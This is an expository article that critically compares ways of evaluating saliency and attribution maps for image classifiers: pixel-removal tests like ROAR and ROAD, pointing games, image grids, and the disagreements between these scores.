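C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the photograph after filling. I stands for mutual information, or how much knowing one thing tells us about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which testers want to measure. The second is the information in the mask itself, and the third can offset it. But if the holes are a uniform grey, anyone can work out the mask from the filled photograph, so the third term drops to zero and no longer offsets the second.

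The leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for one trained on full pictures. A random mask carries no information about the class, which could help explain why removing random pixels reduced accuracy more in ROAR than removing pixels that gradient maps ranked highly.

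The ROAD (RemOve And Debias) test makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Some neighbours are usually missing too, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the result.

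On CIFAR-10, the new fill made the test much more consistent. Eight methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a uniform fill and 0.61 with the new one. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the results with and without it. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the running time to less than 1% of ROAR's.

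The ROAD paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 and on a larger set of food photographs, but not on ImageNet. ROAD fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours, which works well for small gaps. If the test removes a cat's whole head, the fill can only spread the surrounding colours across the gap, leaving an unnaturally smooth patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds a bias towards blurry maps in ROAD too.

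Vandersmissen and Oramas applied ROAD to ImageNet photographs, using the probability left after pixel removal as the score, so lower is better. AdaSISE, an adaptive relative of RISE, came first at 0.166, followed by RISE at 0.170, Grad-CAM at 0.201, Integrated Gradients at 0.292 and SmoothGrad at 0.447. AdaSISE and RISE build smooth maps from enlarged masks, so their scores could reflect better explanations, the test's bias towards smooth maps, or both.

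### Training the network to tolerate a missing patch

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, limit the damage to each photograph by removing only one patch at a time. They divide each photograph into 16 equal patches and fine-tune the network on ImageNet, blanking out one random patch in half of the training photographs. At test time they blank out each patch in turn, so the network receives intact and damaged photographs in the same proportions as in training. Because they choose the patches at random, the position of the blank patch is unrelated to the class. They can also use one fine-tuned network to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

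For each photograph, they record how far the raw score of the target class falls without each patch. They add up the map's relevance inside each patch and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is:

r = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of patches and d is the difference between a patch's two ranks. If a map swaps the top two of four patches but ranks the others correctly, its score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect map scores 1, and random maps average 0. The final score is the mean over the full ImageNet validation set.

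Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 raised its ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. Blanking out the patch whose loss did the most harm left accuracy at 41.94% before fine-tuning and 53.97% after. The fine-tuned network isn't quite the one meant to be explained, but its outputs stayed close to the original's. The probability of the target class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

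Hesse and colleagues tested 23 explanation methods and ran several versions of the test. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-50. Higher is better in every column, but the first column uses a different scale from the other two.

| Method | Step-by-step deletion | One patch, original network | One patch, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
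| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Raw gradients | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |

Grad-CAM clearly leads in step-by-step deletion, but a version of Integrated Gradients scores slightly higher once the network has been trained on images with a missing patch. Grad-CAM's score falls by about a third between the last two columns, while that version of Integrated Gradients barely changes. This suggests that Grad-CAM's earlier lead depended partly on how the network responded to damaged images. The two single-patch tests still produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.89.

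Hesse and colleagues also found a problem with step-by-step deletion that is unrelated to unnatural images. Testers normally make one map from the intact photograph and use it until almost nothing of the photograph is left, so in later steps the map no longer matches the image being tested. Earlier studies had found that maps do better when they ignore the sign of each pixel's contribution. Hesse and colleagues found the same with a fixed map, but when they made a new map after every step, keeping the signs worked better for Integrated Gradients.

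The best methods for explaining an ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 0.25, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, scored 0.797. BagNet-33 classifies photographs from small local features, which suits a test that assumes each patch contributes independently. A network that combines distant parts of the picture may get a low score because removing patches one at a time misses their combined effects. If either of a cat's ears is enough to identify it, removing one will have little effect, and the test will treat both as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test combinations of patches or the detail inside a patch. They think every simple explanation has to approximate the network, and that there is no single correct approximation. Using 64 patches instead of 16 gave a similar ranking, with a correlation of 0.9, but most methods then scored close to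 zero.

### A 2026 ranking on ImageNet

Recent papers still use the original scores despite these objections. Schinagl and colleagues use deletion, insertion, average drop and increase in confidence to compare methods on all 50,000 validation photographs, without retraining the classifier. The table shows some of their results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that cuts a photograph into small square patches and processes them together). The maps explain the class the network predicted.

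| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% | 4.4% | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% | 33.4% | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 13.645 |
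| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% | 0.016 |
| AHA, refined | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% | 0.547 |

TIS removes groups of patches and records how the network responds. For each photograph, MDA searches for the order of patches that gives the best deletion and insertion scores. AHA is the paper's new method.

The refined version of AHA has the best deletion and insertion scores, and TIS is best on the other two measures. These scores are a poor guide to how a method performs in general. Grad-CAM has a far worse average drop than Integrated Gradients here, but it had a far better one in Vandersmissen and Oramas's study of convolutional networks, at 15.0% against 96.9%. The two studies used different networks and test settings, so both results could be right.

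Each figure in the table is an average over three fills: black, grey and a blurred copy of the photograph. The ranking of the methods sometimes changes with the fill. AHA and MDA tie on average insertion at 0.611, but MDA scores higher with the black fill (0.577 to 0.569) and AHA scores higher with the blurred one (0.666 to 0.656).

### Methods trained on the scores

AHA does well on deletion and insertion because it was trained to. It is a separate network that takes a photograph and a target class and produces a map. During training, the classifier scores photographs altered according to the map, and the training process adjusts AHA to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area. Ordinary sorting of pixels by relevance would prevent this, because a tiny change in relevance either swaps two pixels or does nothing, so the training process can't tell which way to adjust AHA. Schinagl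 and colleagues replace the sorting with a smooth approximation that lets pixels be partly removed. For the refined version, they train AHA for three more steps on the photograph it is about to explain.

Deletion and insertion scores reward damage to the image as well as faithfulness, so a method trained on them can learn to find the pixels whose removal confuses the classifier most, whether or not the classifier normally uses them. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular network, so they remove larger regions, vary the size and position of those regions, and penalise isolated bright spots. These precautions make such exploitation harder, but a low area under the deletion curve still mainly confirms that the training succeeded, and this applies even more to the refined version.

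They therefore report extra checks for the unrefined version. On a subset of 5,000 photographs the classifier recognised with high confidence, AHA did best on ROAD, with a gap of 0.555 between removing the least and the most relevant pixels first. The gap was 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. On MAS, a version of deletion and insertion that also accounts for the size of the relevance values, AHA scored 0.471, second to MDA's 0.497. It was also close behind MDA in a comparison with hand-drawn object outlines. AHA therefore does well on more than the exact scores it trained on. But ROAD and MAS are closely related to those scores, and a map can match an outline without being faithful.

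Another of their experiments raises doubts about how specific the maps are to the classifier. They trained AHA to explain one transformer, ViT-B/32, and used its maps for another, ViT-B/16. The difference between the insertion and deletion areas fell from 0.715 to 0.650, still better than the 0.624 that MDA achieved directly on ViT-B/16. When they used maps made for ViT-B/16 on ViT-B/32, the maps scored slightly below MDA's own. Schinagl and colleagues argue that networks which classify correctly tend to rely on similar evidence. Another possible explanation is that any map that outlines the object neatly does well on these scores. AHA is good at outlines because it builds on DINOv3, a large pretrained image model.

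The unrefined version of AHA uses the classifier only to choose which class to explain, so its map would stay the same if the classifier changed but its prediction did not. Schinagl and colleagues show this by adding a white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on them. The network then recognised every sunglasses photograph that contained the circle. AHA, trained on the original network, at first highlighted ordinary features of the class and missed the circle. Over up to five refinement steps with the altered network, its maps shifted towards the circle. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a low deletion area because the experimenters added the circle themselves, although they show the shift only in example pictures and give no success rate.

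## What do bounding boxes, object masks and image grids measure?

Localisation tests check whether the relevance falls on the labelled object. They leave the photograph intact, whereas pixel-changing tests measure how a classifier reacts to a damaged one. Once testers have the relevance map, they don't need to run the network again, but they have to assume that the evidence for a class lies on the object.

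### The pointing game

The simplest localisation test is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Testers choose a class they know is in the photograph, make a map for it and find the map's brightest pixel. If that pixel lies on an object of the class, it counts as a hit. The accuracy for a class is hits / (hits + misses), and the final score is the average over classes. Zhang and colleagues also counted a hit if the pixel was up to 15 pixels outside the object, so that methods with coarse maps would not be penalised for small errors.

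PASCAL VOC07 and COCO are two collections of everyday scenes that often contain several kinds of object. In the pointing game, always choosing the centre of the photograph, without using a network, scored 69.5% on VOC07 and 27.7% on COCO. With one network, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on VOC07, slightly worse than the centre point. Zhang and colleagues call the game trivial for photographs with a large, dominant object. ImageNet has many such photographs, since the bounding box around a labelled object fills more than a third of the photograph on average.

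For ImageNet they used a different test, in which they kept the brighter part of each map, drew the smallest box around it and compared this with the annotated box. The map passed if the area shared by the two boxes was at least half of the area they covered together. A contrastive version of their method, which subtracts the evidence against the class from the evidence for it, had won the pointing game on both collections, but on ImageNet it got 57.0% of the boxes wrong, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. They explain that the contrastive version usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. A map that marks only a cat's face would therefore fail the box test, even if the network used only the face.

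### The energy pointing game

The energy pointing game uses the whole map instead of one pixel. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the object:

energy = Σ A⁺(p) over pixels on the object / Σ A⁺(p) over all pixels

A⁺(p) is the relevance of pixel p, with negative values set to zero. If a map puts 60 units of relevance on the cat and 20 on the sofa, the score is 0.75. A map with the same relevance everywhere scores the fraction of the photograph that the object covers, so the random baseline is higher for large objects. The baseline is also higher with a bounding box than with a mask of the object's exact outline, because the box includes some background.

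The pointing game and the energy pointing game both assume that the network relies on the object rather than its surroundings, but the energy version makes a stronger assumption. Suppose a network gets 60% of its evidence for "lynx" from the animal and 40% from the snow around it. A faithful map would score a hit in the pointing game if its brightest pixel was on the animal, but it would score only 0.6 in the energy pointing game.

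### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In the preprint *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues used both games to test whether a method that works well on one kind of network also works on others. They took their masks from ImageNet-S, which adds pixel-level outlines to ImageNet photographs. They tested 13 methods on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven vision transformers of different designs. Two of the methods need a form of attention that only ViT-B/16 has, so the other 11 ran on all eight networks.

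The pointing game used the smallest upright box around each object mask. These boxes covered 59% of the photograph on average, and random points scored 0.61. The energy pointing game used the masks themselves, which covered only 18%, so a random map would score 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, a version of SmoothGrad based on variance.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box hits | VarGrad, box hits | Grad-CAM, energy in mask | VarGrad, energy in mask |
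|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM scores perfectly against bounding boxes on three networks, but only 51% to 60% of its relevance on those networks falls inside the object mask. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that box scores greatly exaggerate how well Grad-CAM locates objects. They are right that a perfect box score means little when random points score 0.61. However, their comparison replaces both the box with a mask and the brightest pixel with the whole map. Scoring the brightest pixel against the mask would show how much of the drop comes from each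 change.

The mask scores are also better than they look. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores about 1.6 times the random baseline on boxes and 3.2 times on masks. On several of the transformers, Grad-CAM's maps start as a 7 × 7 grid, with each cell 32 pixels wide in the photograph, so they can't follow an outline closely even if every bright cell is on the object.

Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues replaced all relevance values with their absolute values. This counts evidence against a class the same as evidence for it, whereas the formula above ignores evidence against the class. The change can lower the score of a method such as Input×Gradient, which produces negative values, but not that of Grad-CAM, which has already discarded them. The map also explains the class the network predicted, while the mask shows the labelled object. If the network predicts a furniture class for an image of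 a tabby on a sofa, a faithful map marks the sofa and gets a lower score.

### Do rankings transfer between networks?

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing game scores on each network and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

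Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. Eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on ResNet-50, so small differences decide much of the ranking there. All results also come from a single random seed, although methods such as SmoothGrad and RISE use random noise or masks.

The number of photographs is also in doubt. Nishankar and colleagues say they used the same 1,000 for every score, so the share of hits could be any multiple of 0.001. But all 33 pointing game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as are all but one each for MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2. Scores from 50 photographs would be multiples of 0.02, but the paper does not explain the pattern. With 50 photographs, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.014 for 1,000, so Grad-CAM's 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 might not differ from the random baseline.

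Grad-CAM's result on the masks is the clearest evidence that rankings change. Of the six methods scored on them, it ties for first on ResNet-50 and comes last on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues link the failure to EfficientViT's linear attention, which mixes information from the whole photograph into every cell of the final grid. In their check on 20 photographs, the strength of EfficientViT's features varied much less from place to place than that of Swin-B's (coefficient of variation 0.29 against 0.56). A bright cell may therefore be a poor guide to which part of the photograph mattered. VarGrad puts 57% of its relevance on the object for the same network, so the failure probably comes from Grad-CAM and not from the network ignoring the object. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate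 the effects of size and design.

Their other tests give little help in choosing a method. Faithfulness correlation compares the relevance a method assigns to random groups of pixels with the change in the network's output when those pixels are altered. Average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each group had 224 pixels, less than 0.5% of the photograph, so the effect on the output may have been too small to measure. Their stability test added slight disturbances to the photograph. Attention rollout, which traces the attention between patches through the network, had the most stable maps on ViT-B/16. But it scored only 0.64 in the pointing game, and its maps were nearly flat, so they could easily stay the same when the photograph was disturbed.

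The methods differed much more in speed. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per map, while sliding a mask across the photograph took 11 seconds and did not locate objects better overall. Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a fast default, except on networks with linear attention.

### Why localisation is not faithfulness

Suppose nearly all the lynxes in a network's training photographs stood in snow, and the network learned to recognise them by the snow. A faithful map for "lynx" would mark the snow. Its brightest pixel would fall outside the box, which counts as a miss in the pointing game, and most of its relevance would fall outside the mask. A map that marked the animal would do well on both tests but hide the network's mistake, which is the kind people use explanations to find.

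The less faithful method can even score higher when the network relies on the object in some images and on the background in others. For example, a network might rely on the animal in 80 of 100 lynx photographs and on the snow in the other 20. A method that is always faithful then gets 80 hits, while one that marks the most prominent animal regardless of what the network relies on gets 100.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the map for "sink" highlighted the tap instead. They call this a failure and explain that taps and sinks often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was correct. The pointing game can't distinguish this case from one where the map is wrong about what the network used.

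More exact annotation makes this problem worse in one respect. A box around the lynx includes some snow in its corners, so a faithful map that highlights the snow still gets a little credit, but it gets none with a mask, which excludes the snow.

The usual defence of these tests is that networks mostly do rely on the object, so a method that finds it is more likely to be faithful than one that doesn't. This is a reasonable argument for marking down a map that scatters relevance evenly over a photograph of a cat on a plain wall, but a much weaker one for preferring a score of 0.58 to one of 0.53. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that networks are known to use context as well. A gap of 0.05 could therefore come from a few photographs in which one map correctly marked the background. Pointing scores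 also barely correlate with scores from other kinds of test, which would be surprising if pointing scores were a good substitute for faithfulness.

### Image grids

The grid pointing game tries to remove the assumption about backgrounds. Testers combine several photographs of different classes into one picture, usually in a 2 × 2 grid, and make a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive relevance inside that class's cell:

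L = Σ A⁺(p) over pixels in the target cell / Σ A⁺(p) over all pixels

Despite the name, this is an energy score and doesn't depend on the brightest pixel. On an n × n grid, a uniform map scores 1/n², or 0.25 for a 2 × 2 grid. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), the conference version of Rao and colleagues' work, gives the uniform map's score on a 3 × 3 grid as 0.11. The test needs only class labels, not hand-drawn boxes or masks.

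A grid solves the lynx problem in simple cases. If the other three cells show a sports car, a teapot and an orange, the only snow is in the lynx's cell, so a faithful map gets full credit whether the network relies on the snow or the animal. But if a snowmobile replaces the orange, any snow around it can also raise the "lynx" score, and a faithful map that marks that snow loses points. Grids therefore no longer assume that all the evidence is on the object, but they do assume that none of it is in the other cells.

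Similar objects cause the same difficulty. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two species of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog affected the score for the first dog's class. Testers try to prevent this by using only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. These photographs may still contain evidence for other classes, because a high probability only means that one class scored far above the rest. A photograph of one mountain dog may produce high scores for similar breeds and a higher score for the correct one.

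Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested this with mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the target class, so a random map would score 0.5. One set combined tabbies with sports cars, and another combined Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs. With a ResNet-50, scores were much lower on the dogs, and the ranking of the methods varied more between mosaics. Agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.88 for cats and cars but 0.25 for the dogs. A low score on the dogs could mean that the maps were bad or that the network used features both breeds share.

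Fresz and colleagues raise the opposite concern. If all photographs of one class have the same background, and no other class has it, a map that marks the background gets a high score. They consider this a weakness because the score hides the network's bias. But the high score is correct as a measure of faithfulness, because the map shows what the network used. A person would still have to look at the map to find out that the network relied on the background.

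Grids also raise the problem of unnatural pictures again, because networks are trained on single photographs. When Fresz and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 the mosaics of cats and cars, its top prediction was one of the two classes for 27% of the mosaics, the other for 17.5%, and neither for the rest. Both classes were usually among the top five, which suggests that the network still recognised something relevant. But the map explains the network's response to a mosaic, which may differ from its response to a normal photograph.

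Using only photographs that the model classifies confidently narrows the test further, because it leaves out the uncertain ones, for which people may most want an explanation. The score also doesn't depend on where relevance falls within a cell, so a map could put all its relevance on one irrelevant pixel in the right cell and get a perfect score.

### Separating the cells inside the network

Rao and colleagues change the network to rule out evidence from other cells. In their test, DiFull, each photograph in the grid goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end, so the other three cells cannot affect the score for the target cell. A map that marks one of those cells is certainly wrong, whereas boxes and ordinary grids cannot establish that a map is wrong. The researchers also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that mark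 anything resembling the target class, whether or not the network used it.

Grad-CAM marked both corners, although only one could have influenced the score. It averages the gradients over the whole grid, which removes the information about which copy they came from. Gradient methods were almost perfect because the gradient for a pixel disconnected from the score is exactly zero.

On ordinary grids, by contrast, most gradient methods put nearly as much positive relevance outside the target cell as inside when they explained the full network. Grad-CAM did well, but it normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the same part, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on grids therefore comes from having less of the network to explain.

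DiFull provides ground truth only about which cells cannot have influenced the output. It can't show which pixels in the target cell the network used, so a map that marked the sky above a lynx would pass even if the network used the ears. DiFull also alters the network, so the one tested is not quite the one people use. Rao and colleagues' milder version, DiPart, lets each classifier receive some information from neighbouring cells, but it gives up the guarantee for those areas.

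### Boxes and grids in current research

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test to support DAVE, a new method for vision transformers. A transformer recalculates some of its weights for each photograph, so an ordinary gradient mixes the effect of those weights with the effect of small changes in them. DAVE keeps only the effect of the weights, then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated, shifted, flipped and noisy copies of the photograph. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, for a standard ViT and for DINO, a transformer that learned its features without labels.

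| Method | ViT, grid | DINO, grid | ViT, energy in box | DINO, energy in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 32.67 | 33.28 | 55.33 | 69.98 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 | 28.96 | 80.06 | 82.26 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 49.99 | 80.82 | 81.56 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 51.33 | 78.60 | 83.38 |

The two tests can rank the same method very differently. On DINO, LeGrad came second of seven methods on boxes but last on grids, where it barely beat the 25% that a uniform map would get. This is probably because its maps mark whatever stands out in a photograph, almost regardless of the target class. Such maps do well on boxes when there is only one prominent object, but in a grid four objects stand out and only one belongs to the target class.

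DAVE had the best grid score on all four standard transformers in the study, with leads of 1.35 to 11.92 percentage points. On bounding boxes, its lead was at most 2.61 points, and it scored below Chefer-LRP on the standard ViT. The evidence that DAVE localises better than other methods therefore comes mainly from the grids. Wróbel and colleagues built the 500 grids from photographs that the networks classified correctly and with high confidence, so the grid scores come from easy examples.

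Wróbel and colleagues' box scores are hard to interpret because their paper doesn't give a random baseline. In Nishankar and colleagues' study, boxes covered 59% of the photograph. If Wróbel and colleagues' boxes were as large, a uniform map would score 59%, slightly better than Input×Gradient's 55.33% on the ViT. But their study used ImageNet's official boxes, which may cover a smaller share.

Averaging over shifted and noisy copies could explain part of DAVE's lead on grids. Rao and colleagues found that blurring Integrated Gradients maps greatly improved their grid scores, and with a large enough blur the maps beat Grad-CAM on a VGG19. Blurring lets positive and negative relevance cancel out within a neighbourhood, and only the positive remainder counts towards the score, so the score can rise without any new information about the network. Applying the same blur to the competing methods'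 maps would show how much of DAVE's lead remains.

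## Do the different scores agree?

An explanation method that ranks first on one score often ranks near the bottom on another, even with the same photographs and network. Vandersmissen and Oramas used pixel-changing scores and the pointing game to compare eight methods on ImageNet validation photographs: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), RISE, AdaSISE, occlusion with a sliding square, and TAME, which trains a small extra network to turn the classifier's internal grids into a map. Each map explained the labelled class, even if the network had predicted a different one.

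It is unclear how many photographs the study used. The 2023 version used all 50 validation photographs from each of 100 classes, or 5,000 in total. The published version describes the full set of 50,000, but its abstract still mentions a subset. The published version also gives the same accuracies as the 2023 version (75.6% for ResNet-50 and 71.9% for VGG16), although a sample ten times larger would probably have changed them slightly.

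The table shows their results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 14.0% | 91.9% |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 | 47.1% | 92.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 15.0% | 86.3% |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 27.5% | 83.3% |
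| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 | 66.3% | 80.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 94.8% | 83.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 96.9% | 81.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 97.0% | 89.5% |

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score but comes seventh on insertion, ROAD and the pointing game. RISE is first on insertion and average drop but sixth on deletion.

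Vandersmissen and Oramas say that VGG16 leads to the same conclusions. This holds for average drop, which ranks the eight methods in the same order on both networks, but the two ROAD rankings are unrelated, with a correlation of −0.02. With VGG16, RISE falls from second place to last on ROAD, scoring 0.367 compared with 0.202 for the next-worst method, and SmoothGrad rises from last place to a tie for second. The paper doesn't explain RISE's result. RISE still leads on average drop and the pointing game with VGG16, so the ROAD figure may be an error.

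### Do insertion and deletion contradict each other?

Vandersmissen and Oramas also calculated correlations between the scores, after reversing some so that higher was always better. The correlation between insertion and deletion ranged from −0.64 to −0.72, depending on the explanation method. They conclude that the two scores reflect opposite ideas of a good map, because insertion measures how well the network does with only the most relevant pixels, while deletion measures how badly it does without them.

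Insertion and deletion scores measure different things, but the same map can do well on both. For example, if a network recognises a cat only by its face, a map that marks the face will have good scores on both. Schinagl and colleagues' refined version of AHA had the best insertion and deletion scores in their comparison, although they had trained it on both.

The negative correlations could also come from differences between the photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas calculated each correlation over photographs, for one explanation method at a time. They were therefore comparing, for example, Grad-CAM's map of one photograph with Grad-CAM's map of another, and the network may be much more confident about one of the two. As a simplified model, suppose that

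insertion = p · a and deletion = p · b

Here p is the probability of the class for the intact photograph, and a and b depend on the quality of the map. Two photographs with equally good maps might both have an a of 2/3 and a b of 1/6. If p is 0.9 for the first photograph, its insertion area is 0.60 and its deletion area is 0.15. If p is 0.3 for the second, its areas are 0.20 and 0.05. The first does better on insertion and worse on deletion only because its p is higher. Over many photographs, this would produce a negative correlation.

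This explanation is inferred from how the scores work. Vandersmissen and Oramas did not test it, but several of their results fit it. The network misclassified about a quarter of the photographs, and p must be low for many of these because the explanations were for the labelled class. Deletion and ROAD both measure the probability that remains after pixels are removed, so both should rise with p, and their correlations are strongly positive. Average drop divides by p, which removes much of the effect, and its correlations with insertion are weak.

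The eight methods' average scores all cover the same photographs, so comparing the averages removes the differences between photographs. The last column of the next table gives the rank correlations between these averages for ResNet-50.

| Pair of scores | Over photographs, for one method at a time | Over the averages of the eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 | −0.62 |
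| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 | 0.90 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Insertion and average drop | −0.35 to 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Insertion and pointing game | −0.22 to −0.13 | 0.50 |

The correlation between two scores across photographs is a poor guide to whether they would lead someone to choose the same method. Insertion and ROAD are negatively correlated across photographs, yet they rank the eight methods in almost the same order. Deletion and ROAD have a strong positive correlation but rank the methods differently.

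Vandersmissen and Oramas note that ROAD takes much longer to run than deletion with a blurred fill and that the two correlate strongly, so they suggest weighing ROAD's theoretical advantages against its running time. But the figures for deletion with a uniform fill show that two scores can correlate strongly across photographs and still rank the methods differently. Anyone who wants to replace ROAD with a faster score should first check that the ranking stays the same.

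They also advise against the pointing game, partly because its correlations with the other scores are mostly close to zero. But those correlations are also calculated across photographs, and most methods hit the object in more than 80% of them, which leaves little variation to correlate. When the scores are averaged for each method, the pointing game has a correlation of 0.50 with insertion, which suggests that the two scores may have more in common. The stronger objection to the pointing game is that a network may rely on something other than the object.

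Insertion and deletion still have a correlation of −0.62 across the method averages, which gives some support to the idea that they are opposite scores. But with only eight methods, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance more than one time in ten. Some of the methods, such as RISE and AdaSISE, are also closely related, so there are fewer than eight independent cases.

A better test would rank the eight maps of each photograph by insertion and again by deletion, correlate the two rankings, and average the correlations over all photographs. The network's initial confidence would then be the same for every map in a comparison. If the average correlation was still strongly negative, the two scores would rank different maps highest. If it was close to zero or positive, most of the published correlation would come from differences in confidence between photographs.

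*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) supports the confidence explanation with maps from nine methods on 12 networks, some trained normally and others trained to resist small, deliberate changes to a photograph. Insertion and deletion disagreed about the maps here too, and both correlated strongly with the network's confidence. The paper suggests that the two scores reflected differences in the networks' confidence rather than the quality of the maps. Two localisation scores agreed well with each other, with a correlation of 0.82 for correctly classified photographs, but only weakly with insertion and deletion.

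### Grainy and smooth maps

The scores also disagree because the maps differ in texture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produce sparse maps, with high relevance on only a few scattered pixels, while Grad-CAM and RISE produce smooth ones. Vandersmissen and Oramas measured the effect of texture by blurring the sparse maps and scoring them again.

| Score | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, blurred | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, blurred |
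|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 96.9% | 45.0% | 97.0% | 49.1% |
| Insertion | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.387 | 0.565 |
| Deletion | 0.059 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| ROAD | 0.292 | 0.213 | 0.447 | 0.185 |
| Pointing game | 81.7% | 82.1% | 89.5% | 89.0% |

Blurring adds no information about the network, but it halved the average drop of both methods and would have moved SmoothGrad from last place to third on ROAD. A large part of the gap between these methods and Grad-CAM therefore has to do with texture. The improvement may still be real, because the relevance of a single pixel is noisy and averaging it with its neighbours may give a better estimate of which part of the photograph mattered.

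Blurring had the opposite effect on deletion. It more than doubled the area for Integrated Gradients, which made the map look worse. Vandersmissen and Oramas point out that a network's score falls very quickly when the pixels with the highest gradients are removed, and that adversarial attacks use the same weakness to fool networks with tiny changes. They argue that insertion works better with smooth maps because the filters in a convolutional network respond to connected areas but only weakly to scattered dots.

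The ROAD results help explain why Integrated Gradients scores well on deletion. Both tests remove the most relevant pixels and differ mainly in how they fill the gaps, yet Integrated Gradients comes first on deletion and seventh on ROAD. Some of its lead on deletion probably comes from the speckled damage that a uniform fill leaves. ROAD has the opposite bias, towards smooth maps, because its fill may largely restore isolated pixels.

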